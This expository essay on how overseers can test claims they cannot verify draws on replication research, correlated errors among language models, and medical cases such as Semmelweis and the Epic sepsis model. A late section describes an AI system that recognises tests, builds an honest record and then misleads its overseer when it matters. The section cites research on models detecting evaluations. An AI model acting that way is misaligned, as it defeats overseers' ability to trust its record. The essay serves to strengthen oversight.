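Acting on a forecast sometimes prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. If a laboratory cancels every experiment that the system expects to fail, it will never find out which of them would have worked. The system's record will include only the experiments it approved, so it would look just as good even if the system were rejecting excellent ideas. The laboratory can check for this by running a random sample of the rejected experiments. Suppose the system rejects 900 experiments and the laboratory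 runs 45 of them anyway. If all 45 fail, the 3/n rule puts the share of good ideas among the rejected ones below about 7%. Running 45 failed experiments may take a lot of resources, but the laboratory can't get the same information from its existing records.

Other claims, such as a judgment that one theory is deeper than another, have no outcome to score. Researchers can measure how often a system agrees with experts on them, but agreement doesn't show who is right. Some claims are true or false but nobody can check them, such as a claim about what an AI system would do in a situation that its developers can't safely create. Wei Dai's hypothesis C, that a source is right only where people can check, applies fully to these claims, and no number of passed tests on checkable cases can rule it out.

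## Replication, and the reply that the replicator lacked the skill

An overseer can also check whether an unexplained claim holds up on new data. If an AI system claims that experiments with a certain setting usually fail, another laboratory can run new experiments with it and count the failures, even if nobody knows why the setting causes them. But when a second team does not find a reported pattern, the people who reported it sometimes answer that the second team lacked the skill. An overseer can't simply dismiss this answer, because some experiments do depend on skills that nobody has written down.

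### How often published findings hold up

The largest recent body of evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, who published their main results in *Nature* in April 2026. They drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, all published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) defines the terms that SCORE used:

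- Reproducibility means that the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. In the earlier example, someone would recount the 370 failures in the 400 old experiments.
- Robustness means that other reasonable analyses of the same data give similar results. Another analyst might leave out experiments that stopped because of a power cut.
- Replicability means that the finding also appears in new data, so someone would have to run new experiments.

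To test reproducibility, Miske and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it for only 24%. They reanalysed 143 papers and reproduced the published result at least approximately for 74% of them, and precisely for 54%. When the original researchers had shared both data and code, the rate of at least approximate reproduction was 91%. To test robustness, Aczel and colleagues had at least five analysts independently reanalyse each of 100 papers. Only 34% of these reanalyses produced an effect very close to the original, though 74% led to the same conclusion.

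Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers with new data. By the usual standard, which requires a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome and one of 0.10 for 1%, so even a real pattern may be much less useful than the first report suggests. Small samples don't explain most of the failures, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

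The 49% is a rough figure. The researchers chose 1,500 eligible papers at random, but teams started work on only 198, depending on their resources and interests, and psychology was overrepresented. The success rate also varied widely with how replication was judged, from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen methods. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with the original study, so the original result counted as evidence for itself.

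Some of the fall in effect size was to be expected, because Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, and a study is more likely to get one if luck has exaggerated the effect. An AI system that searches through many patterns and reports the most striking ones will also tend to report exaggerated effects. Suppose it examines 1,000 settings that make no difference, each used in ten experiments, and half of all experiments fail whatever the setting. By luck alone, about 11 of these settings will have at least nine failures out of ten. All 11 would seem to cause failure, but new experiments with them would fail only about half the time.

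People were fairly good at predicting which findings would replicate. SCORE collected forecasts through structured group discussions and through markets in which people traded on the outcomes. By the best-performing measure for each method, the group forecasts were right 76% of the time and the market forecasts 78%. Choosing the best measure probably makes these figures slightly too high, but guessing would have been right only about half the time. An overseer who can't replicate every claim could therefore use such forecasts to decide which to replicate first.

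Three automated methods, including a prediction market run by bots, did not predict replication consistently. This result is weak evidence about current language models, though. GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments well in the study by Hewitt and colleagues described earlier.

### The experimenter's regress

When a replication fails, either the original claim was wrong or the second experiment wasn't a proper test of it. No replication matches the original in every way. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus mattered, and researchers can be wrong about that.

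Harry Collins found a deeper problem while studying the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from violent cosmic events. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but other teams got negative results. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, restates an argument he first made in 1975. Experiments take tacit skill, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done one properly is to see whether it gives the right result. But the scientists disagree about what the right result is. They need a good detector to learn whether detectable waves exist, and they need to know whether detectable waves exist to tell which detectors are good. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress, and he thinks it can make an argument endless.

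For most physicists, the argument about Weber ended around 1975. According to a summary on Cardiff University's website, other researchers had published ambivalent results, which could mean either that there were no waves or that the researchers lacked the skill to find them. Then a physicist named Garwin stated flatly that Weber was wrong, and others followed. Weber and his supporters never accepted this.

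The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin objected that scientists have better ways to settle such disputes. *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his argument that they can test their instruments and rule out sources of error without first agreeing on the disputed result. Even if an experiment takes tacit skill to carry out, people may still be able to show that it was carried out well.

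Later gravitational-wave researchers had a check of this kind. A few people secretly inserted fake signals into the detectors' data, and the rest of the team had to analyse them as if they might be real. Collins notes that the scientists still had to agree on many assumptions before they could decide what the data meant, but the check narrows the dispute. A team that has found several planted signals and then sees nothing has a far better claim to competence than an untested team. The black-box studies of fingerprint examiners rely on the same idea.

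### "Intuitive flair"

A dispute in psychology shows the appeal to skill in practice. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues published an experiment on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a supply that runs down with use. Some of their 67 participants did a tedious task before a harder one, and they found a very large effect. Two later projects tested the idea, one in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and the other in 36 laboratories with 3,531. Both found small effects that weren't statistically significant.

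Baumeister replied that getting a significant result with a sample of ten had often required "intuitive flair", and that such skills matter much less with a sample of 50. But luck would produce the same pattern. Suppose 40 researchers each look for an effect that doesn't exist. At the usual 5% threshold, about two will get a significant result, one of them in the predicted direction, and the researcher who got that one may well believe she has flair.

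In *The Psychologist's Green Thumb*, the philosopher Sophia Crüwell asks what kind of skill the replicator would have to lack. Anyone can make soup by following a recipe. Pastry is harder, because a recipe can't fully convey which shade of golden-brown is right, but a good baker can teach it, and someone who makes brioche can learn to make croissants. A potion takes magic, which nobody can describe or pass on. Crüwell thinks psychology is like pastry. The replicators of ego depletion already had the relevant kind of skill. The first author of one project was a professor who had published on the subject, and one of Baumeister's collaborators led the other. If they still lacked some essential skill, it would have to be one that nobody can describe or teach.

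Crüwell also argues that an appeal to magic violates the norms of science, because it lets the original researcher dismiss any criticism and makes a result depend on who obtained it. That is a good reason not to let the appeal settle a dispute, but it doesn't show that such skills don't exist. Her other explanations for the failed replications undermine the appeal more. The effect may be weak, the original researchers may have used methods that often produce false positives, or they may have left important details out of their report.

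An AI system could have a skill that seems like magic in this sense, since people may be unable to describe or learn it. But a company can let a critic try its model on new cases, which a psychologist can't do with their own flair. The company therefore doesn't need to ask anyone to take the skill on trust.

### Testing the appeal to skill

If replications fail because the replicators ignore expert advice, following the advice should help. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 11 findings from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which had tried to replicate 100 published findings and succeeded less than 40% of the time. In these 11 cases, the original researchers had raised concerns about the replication design before data collection, and the replicators had not fully addressed them. Only one of the 11 replications had succeeded.

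Ebersole and colleagues took ten of the disputed designs, revised them to meet the concerns, and sent them to the original researchers or other experts for review. For one study, the experts wanted students from elite universities instead of people recruited online. For another, with young children, they wanted the comparison pictures to show frogs instead of caterpillars. Several laboratories then ran both the old and the revised version of each study. The median total sample was about 1,280 people, compared with 76 in the original studies.

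| Version | Median effect (correlation) |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications | 0.11 |
| Old designs, larger samples | 0.04 |
| Revised designs, larger samples | 0.05 |

The experts' changes made almost no difference, raising the average effect by 0.002 or 0.014 depending on the method of analysis. Two of the ten revised designs produced a significant effect and none of the old ones did, which is only weak evidence that the advice sometimes helped.

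Hans IJzerman, a member of the team, cautions in the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* (2020) that this doesn't make expertise irrelevant. All the findings had been disputed, and perhaps no advice could have made them replicate. The study also tested only advice that experts could put in writing, so the revised designs would have left out any skill the original researchers couldn't describe.

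Comparing more and less experienced replicators could reveal a skill of that kind. Bench, Rivera and colleagues made this comparison in *Does expertise matter in replication?* (2017), using 97 of the 100 replications in the Reproducibility Project. Teams with at least ten publications found an average effect of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for the rest, but they had also chosen studies with larger original effects (0.44 on average, compared with 0.34). Once Bench and colleagues adjusted for this, experience no longer predicted the result, so the gap between the teams doesn't by itself support Baumeister. Experience seems to have helped the teams recognise sturdy findings, which fits SCORE's evidence that people can forecast replication. The sample was too small to rule out that it also helped them run the experiments.

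Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, avoided the problem of choice by comparing laboratories that had all repeated the same study. They examined 100 replications of five studies and measured expertise by the h-index. A researcher has an h-index of ten if ten of her papers have at least ten citations each. Overall, the index didn't predict the size of the effect. For ego depletion, researchers with a higher index found smaller effects, though this link disappeared when Protzko and Schooler averaged the index over each team.

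The h-index is a crude measure, because someone can write widely cited papers and still be bad at running experiments. Most of the replicators also had a low index, with a median of four. But anyone who rejects this measure needs to propose another, because if "skilled" means "able to find ego depletion", no failed replication could count against the effect.

### When an appeal to skill is legitimate

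Sometimes a replication does fail because the replicators made a mistake. One study that Protzko and Schooler examined was on verbal overshadowing, in which people who describe a face become worse at picking it out of a line-up. Thirty-one laboratories were already collecting data when someone noticed that the timing in their instructions differed from the original. The effect did not replicate with the wrong timing, but it did when the organisers corrected the instructions and ran the study again. The effect's defenders could say exactly what had gone wrong, and a new test supported them.

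A similar question arose when researchers failed to replicate the Mozart effect, the claim that listening to Mozart improves spatial abilities. Frances Rauscher, who had first reported the effect, answered that they had measured the wrong ability. She said that the music helps with tasks that involve space and time together, not with recognising shapes. *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes an analysis by the philosopher Uljana Feest, who sees this as progress because researchers could now test an assumption that had been tacit. Only further experiments could show whether Rauscher's answer was right.

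Even a skill that nobody can put into words can pass this kind of test. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes how laboratories in Britain and the United States failed for about 20 years to reproduce a Moscow group's measurements of the quality of sapphire. Western physicists suspected that the measurements were wrong. A Glasgow team eventually matched them after members of the two groups worked together in person. Like Crüwell's pastry chefs, the Russians could teach their skill by example, and the people who learned it got the same result.

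A little probability theory shows what separates these cases from Baumeister's reply. Let T be the claim that the original finding is true, and F the fact that a replication failed. Then

P(T | F) / P(not T | F) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | not T)].

*Reproducibility of Scientific Results* gives the example of an admirer of the original researcher who thinks the finding is 50 times as likely to be true as false. If a failed replication is half as likely when the finding is true as when it is false, the first failure lowers the odds to 25 to 1. After ten failures, some more informative than others, the odds are about 0.54 to 1, so even the admirer should think the finding is probably false.

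An appeal to skill is a claim about the last ratio. If a clumsy team would fail whether or not the finding is true, that ratio is 1 and the team's failure is no evidence. The defender may be right about this, but she then has to say whose failure would be evidence. Suppose she names three laboratories in advance and expects each to succeed with a probability of 80%. If the effect doesn't exist, each has only about a 2.5% chance of finding it by luck. One failure then multiplies the odds that the effect exists by 0.2/0.975, or about 0.21. If all three laboratories fail independently, her odds drop from 50 to 1 to about 0.43 to 1. But if she decides who was skilled only after seeing the results, she can excuse every failure and her odds will never fall.

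An appeal to skill deserves weight only if whoever makes it predicts, before the test, who will succeed and under what conditions. An overseer can hold an AI company to the same rule. Suppose a smaller model fails to confirm a larger model's claim about which experiments will break down, and the company says the smaller model isn't good enough. The overseer can ask the company to list which models should be able to see the pattern, and in which kinds of experiment, then test those models on experiments that nobody has run yet. If the listed models do no better than the rest, the company can no longer blame the smaller model's lack of skill.

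### Why a second model is not an independent replicator

The 31 laboratories in the verbal overshadowing project all used the same wrong timing, so having many laboratories didn't protect against the mistake. AI models can also share mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that models with similar training data or designs tend to make correlated errors. If an overseer asks a second model whether the first one's claim is right, nobody collects new data, so in SCORE's terms she has added another analyst rather than a replication.

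There is a simple way to estimate how much a group of models is worth. Suppose n models make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If the variance of one model's error is σ², the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m fully independent models it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

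Ten models with an error correlation ρ of 0.6 therefore count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number of independent models, m, can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent models with the same individual error rates. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, though an overseer who assumed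 their errors were independent would have been almost certain of those answers.

Other measurements point the same way, on quite different tasks:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time.
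- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that are less sensitive to extreme values. At 0.65, the 15 models would count as about 1.5.

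These correlations don't prove that shared training data is the cause. Some questions mislead nearly everyone, and an answer key can be wrong, although the study of numerical estimates checked its key and found that errors in it explained little. The cause makes little difference to an overseer who is counting votes, but it matters more if she wants to find a model that doesn't share the error.

Choosing a replicator model from another developer reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors, but also that more accurate models have more highly correlated errors, even across companies. If that trend continues, models will become less useful for replicating one another's findings as they become more accurate.

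Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept a particular false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2%. So an overseer may gain more from a more accurate checker than from one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

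Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 8.9% and 9.8% respectively. With another way of reading that activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, up to 37% were false.

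The effective number of votes can also make a group look safer than it is, because it depends only on how errors are related in pairs. As with the four-sided die described earlier, pairwise figures don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, although a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer on those problems. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

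An overseer can catch some shared errors without knowing the answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. If both models accept only the false claim, this check misses the error, as the consistency checks described earlier would.

She can also measure the correlation directly by giving the models past cases with known outcomes and comparing their mistakes. If ten models provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, an eleventh would add almost nothing, and the money is better spent on new experiments. Another laboratory could test the claim about the risky setting by running 20 experiments with its own code and equipment. Those experiments could go wrong in other ways, but their results wouldn't depend on what any of the models had read.

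## When a pattern stops holding, and what an explanation would add

A pattern can hold in several laboratories and fail in the next, and an overseer who doesn't know why it held will struggle to predict when it will fail. But nobody benefits from the pattern while waiting for an explanation. Doctors have often had to choose between acting on a result they couldn't explain and waiting. The best-known case began in Vienna in the 1840s.

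### Hand-washing in Vienna

The city's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in Clinic 1, midwives worked in Clinic 2, and which one a woman went to depended mostly on the day she arrived. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, killed far more women in Clinic 1. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, tried several explanations. He wondered whether a priest who rang a bell on his way to dying women was frightening the others, but when the priest stopped ringing it, the death rate didn't change.

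In March 1847 a colleague died after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from autopsies to the women they examined. In mid-May he had them start washing their hands in chlorine. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the death rates in Clinic 1 from his records:

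| Period | Women | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 (washing starts mid-month) | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

The 4.9% is a problem for Semmelweis, because the rate had more than halved before anyone washed. He pointed out that another physician had replaced him that winter, and that this physician and his students rarely did autopsies. Semmelweis, who did them regularly, returned in late March, and the rate rose sharply in April. The early figures also understate the danger, because in bad months the hospital had moved sick women from Clinic 1 to other wards, where their deaths didn't count against the clinic. These transfers largely stopped once the washing began.

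Most professors of obstetrics in Europe still rejected Semmelweis's conclusion. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, put much of the blame on a supporter who published the results too early, at the end of 1847. The death rate was 3.0% in the first seven months of handwashing and apparently 5.6% in the five months before, and Semmelweis's superior attributed the difference to natural variation. The 5.6% was probably too low, because Semmelweis's table lists 912 births for February 1847, about three times as many as in the months around it. If the true number was 312, the earlier rate was 7.8%. Semmelweis didn't publish the much better results for 1848 until 1861.

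Doctors had other reasons to resist the result. A professor in Copenhagen doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could kill anyone. Most doctors on the Continent blamed disease on bad air. Accepting the result would also have meant admitting that doctors had caused the deaths of thousands of women.

Lynøe and colleagues believe that Semmelweis's colleagues might have accepted hand-washing as a "black box procedure" if he had left out his hypothesis. This is speculation, but many doctors did adopt the washing while rejecting the theory. But the theory was useful to Semmelweis himself. Although it was partly wrong and he knew nothing of bacteria, it helped him find a gap in the washing rule. In the autumn of 1847 the death rate rose again, partly because doctors had examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb and then gone on to other patients without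 washing. The rule to wash after autopsies didn't cover this. Semmelweis extended his theory to decaying matter from living patients and had the doctors wash between examinations, and in 1848 the rate fell to 1.3%, the same as in Clinic 2.

### Tested results before theories

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine is often right to put tested accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. Convincing theories did a lot of harm. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would make it less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show that the theory was false. London adds that doctors often base their own judgments on associations they can't state. If a hospital chooses a less accurate AI system because it provides explanations, some patients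 will go undiagnosed.

London wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, and he wants that testing to include data from varied places and trials that measure whether patients do better.

Other philosophers have replied that the most accurate system may not be the best one for patients, because the benefit also depends on how doctors use its output. Suppose an opaque system detects 95% of cases, but doctors can't tell which of its alerts are correct and act on only 60% of those that are, so 57% of the sick patients get treated. If a readable system detects 85% and doctors act on 80% of its correct alerts, 68% get treated. This is a good objection to comparing systems on accuracy alone, but a weaker one to London's position, since the trials he asks for would show which system helps more. Readable reasons might also lead doctors to act on more false alarms, as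 they led people to accept wrong answers in the experiments on AI advisers described earlier.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, set a higher standard for claims about causes. On their view, which philosophers call the Russo–Williamson thesis, researchers normally have to establish two things before they have established that A causes B. A and B must be correlated even after allowing for other factors, C, that could produce the correlation:

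P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C).

There must also be a mechanism linking A to B that can account for the correlation. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, stresses that researchers need to establish only that such a mechanism exists, not how it works in detail.

The second condition is needed because correlations can arise for many reasons, including chance, a common cause, or a difference in how researchers treated or measured two groups. In Williamson's example, two large studies found that certain cancers were more common among the heaviest mobile phone users, but the evidence for any mechanism was weak. The International Agency for Research on Cancer therefore thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation and did not treat the causal claim as established.

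Russo and Williamson also cite Semmelweis, whose claim about hand disinfection won general acceptance only after the discovery of germs supplied a mechanism. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, grants that this may describe what doctors did, but denies that they were right to do it. He argues that if nobody had discovered germs, the thesis would allow us to dismiss hand disinfection today, however much evidence for it we had gathered since. He adds that Turks knew for centuries that water turns the liquor raki cloudy, without knowing why.

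Defenders of the thesis have two replies. First, Williamson distinguishes establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution. Handwashing takes little effort and could prevent deaths, so a hospital could reasonably start it before anyone had established that it works. Second, Semmelweis had more evidence of a mechanism than he usually gets credit for. Scholl (2013) argues that Semmelweis's animal experiments were an important part of his case. In the first series, seven of nine rabbits exposed to infected matter developed damage like that in the dead women, though a second series gave ambiguous results.

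Smoking is a harder case for the thesis. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places, although the mechanism was only plausible at the time. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, doubts that precaution alone could justify such measures, because a mistaken campaign would have wasted money and damaged public trust. The philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a weaker thesis that requires only a plausible mechanism. Wilde thinks this version gives up part of the original motivation, that causal claims in medicine should explain why people fall ill.

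The dispute matters less to an overseer than it first seems to. Williamson accepts that clinical studies alone sometimes suffice to establish a causal claim, because good enough studies can rule out the other explanations and so show that some mechanism must exist. An overseer can therefore accept an AI system's causal claim without knowing how the cause works if the experiments behind it are strong. But a long list of past cases in which A went with B is not such an experiment, and treating it as one can lead to deaths.

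### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study in the United States that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Neural networks predicted deaths most accurately, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. But a third method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

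Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well. If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that one fault, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they had no way to find any others. Perhaps pregnant women also got extra care, and the networks had therefore learned that pregnancy was protective. So the researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

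Testing the networks on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care. More accurate predictions of deaths under existing care would even have made the asthma pattern look more trustworthy.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. It adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts, so a doctor can see what asthma contributes and redraw that part. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so it lost little or no accuracy by being readable here. The model again rated asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.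 According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-learning program of the 1990s had missed the pattern for chest pain, though the neural networks had probably learned it. People can therefore use a readable model to find misleading patterns that an opaque one may have learned from the same data, but they may not find all of them.

London, by contrast, sees no bias in the networks if the aim is to predict who will die under standard care. He thinks the mistake would have been to use them for a decision that nobody had tested them on. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, partly agrees, since he considers the unrepaired model right for a health insurer but not for treatment decisions. They differ over how to catch the problem in time. London would rely on a trial of the actual decision, but in this case people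 spotted the problem in a readable rule before a trial could put patients at risk.

### Predicting and intervening

Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under the usual intensive care, but 25% would die if doctors sent them home. Then

P(death | asthma) = 5%,

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 25%.

The word "do" marks something that a person changes rather than observes. Records of past patients can give the 5% very precisely and still contain no information about the 25%, because doctors never sent these patients home.

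The same confusion could arise with the 400 experiments in the running example, of which 370 broke down. Suppose engineers turn on the risky setting only when a run is already in trouble. An AI system that predicts failure whenever the setting is on will usually be right, and an overseer can use its forecasts to plan for failed runs. But if she bans the setting, she may lose the 30 runs that the setting saved.

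She can test the setting's effect without understanding how it works. She takes 200 runs that are already in trouble and turns the setting on in 100 of them, chosen at random. If 92 of those fail and all 100 of the others do, the setting helps, even though nearly every run that uses it fails. So before accepting a claim, she should ask whether she needs it to predict something or to change something, because a record of good predictions supports only the first use.

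### A sepsis model away from home

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals, offers a model that warns of sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes the model as a form of logistic regression that Epic developed and tested on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on adults admitted to their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of these stays.

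Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. At Michigan it was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. The model also raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients, as MedCity News (2021) reported, and caught few cases that clinicians had missed.

Epic and the researchers had counted different things as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not what matters to patients. A billing code partly reflects what doctors noticed and charged for, so a model can predict the code well without warning them of anything new.

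People can understand this kind of model, but hospitals couldn't see how this one worked because Epic kept it secret. The missing knowledge was therefore relational in Collins's sense. Publishing the formula might not have been enough, though, since the weights alone don't show how the developer decided who had sepsis. An overseer should therefore ask what counted as a correct answer in a system's training and tests, which she can do without any technical knowledge.

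Later studies suggest that Michigan's result was not a fluke. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. TechTarget describes a review that searched for studies up to August 2025 and included 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model averaged an AUC of 0.65, and none of the tools averaged more than 0.79.

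Newer models look better but still have problems. Wong and others tested a new sepsis model at four large US health systems and found that it distinguished patients better, but its performance varied a lot between institutions, and it still raised many alerts, most of them false. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. They tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, in the emergency departments of a community health system in Ohio. Across four sites and about 205,000 visits, its AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epic's, because the patients and settings differed. They do show that a learned pattern can still work well in a new place, but hospitals had to test it there to find out.

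### Leakage and shortcuts

Some patterns fail because they were never as reliable as their test scores suggested. One cause is leakage, which happens when information that won't be available in real use gets into a model's training or test data. Suppose a sepsis model's inputs include whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. It will do very well on old records, because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. But at the bedside, its alert will arrive after the doctor has already acted. Leakage also occurs when the same patient appears in both the training and test data, so the model's score may partly reflect memorization.

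Leakage is common. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2023 that it had affected 294 papers in 17 fields, and their running list has since grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These are only the cases that someone looked for and found, so they don't show what share of all papers has it.

Shortcut learning is harder to catch because the clue is available in real use. The model relies on something that accompanies the answer in its data but may not elsewhere, like the snow in the husky photos. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data contain a likely example. The model rated patients as lower risk when doctors had not ordered a certain blood test, probably because doctors tend to skip the test for people who look healthy. The model was in effect relying on the doctors' judgment. If another hospital gave everyone the test, this clue would disappear, even though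 the disease would be the same.

Even a model with no shortcuts can do worse when the mix of cases changes. Such a difference between the cases used for learning or testing and the cases in real use is called distribution shift. Suppose a system is right on 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the test cases are unfamiliar, it scores

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%.

If 30% of the cases in real use are unfamiliar, the system's accuracy falls to 84.5%, even though the system hasn't changed. The overseer could correct for this if she could tell which cases are unfamiliar. That is difficult with tacit skill, because nobody knows which features the system depends on.

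### When the claimant can tell a test from real use

The claimant, like the world, may change between the test and real use. A record of correct answers supports the next answer only if the claimant produces both in the same way. Someone with an interest in the outcome may answer honestly when nothing is at stake, build up a good record, and then mislead the overseer on the one question that matters to them. If they can recognise a test, they can do this at no risk. This applies equally to a company that prepares its product for a known benchmark and to an AI system with its own goals.

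AI systems can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model failed to notice a test, though the finding doesn't show that models behave differently when they notice one.

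More tests of the same kind don't help, because a claimant that recognises one will probably recognise them all. The overseer can mix test cases into real work, as the Houston laboratory did, and include some in which the claimant would have the same reason to mislead her. If the claimant provides a derivation, as in the Riemann case, its motives don't matter.

### Knowing where a pattern will fail

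A good explanation lets people predict where a pattern will fail, as two of Williamson's examples from cancer research show. The chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not conclude that it causes cancer in people. The agency had no human studies of benzo[a]pyrene that measured both exposure and cancer, but it classed the chemical as a human carcinogen because researchers knew in detail how it causes cancer in animals and had excellent evidence that it acts the same way in people. A record of tumours in animals could not have separated these cases, because both chemicals cause them.

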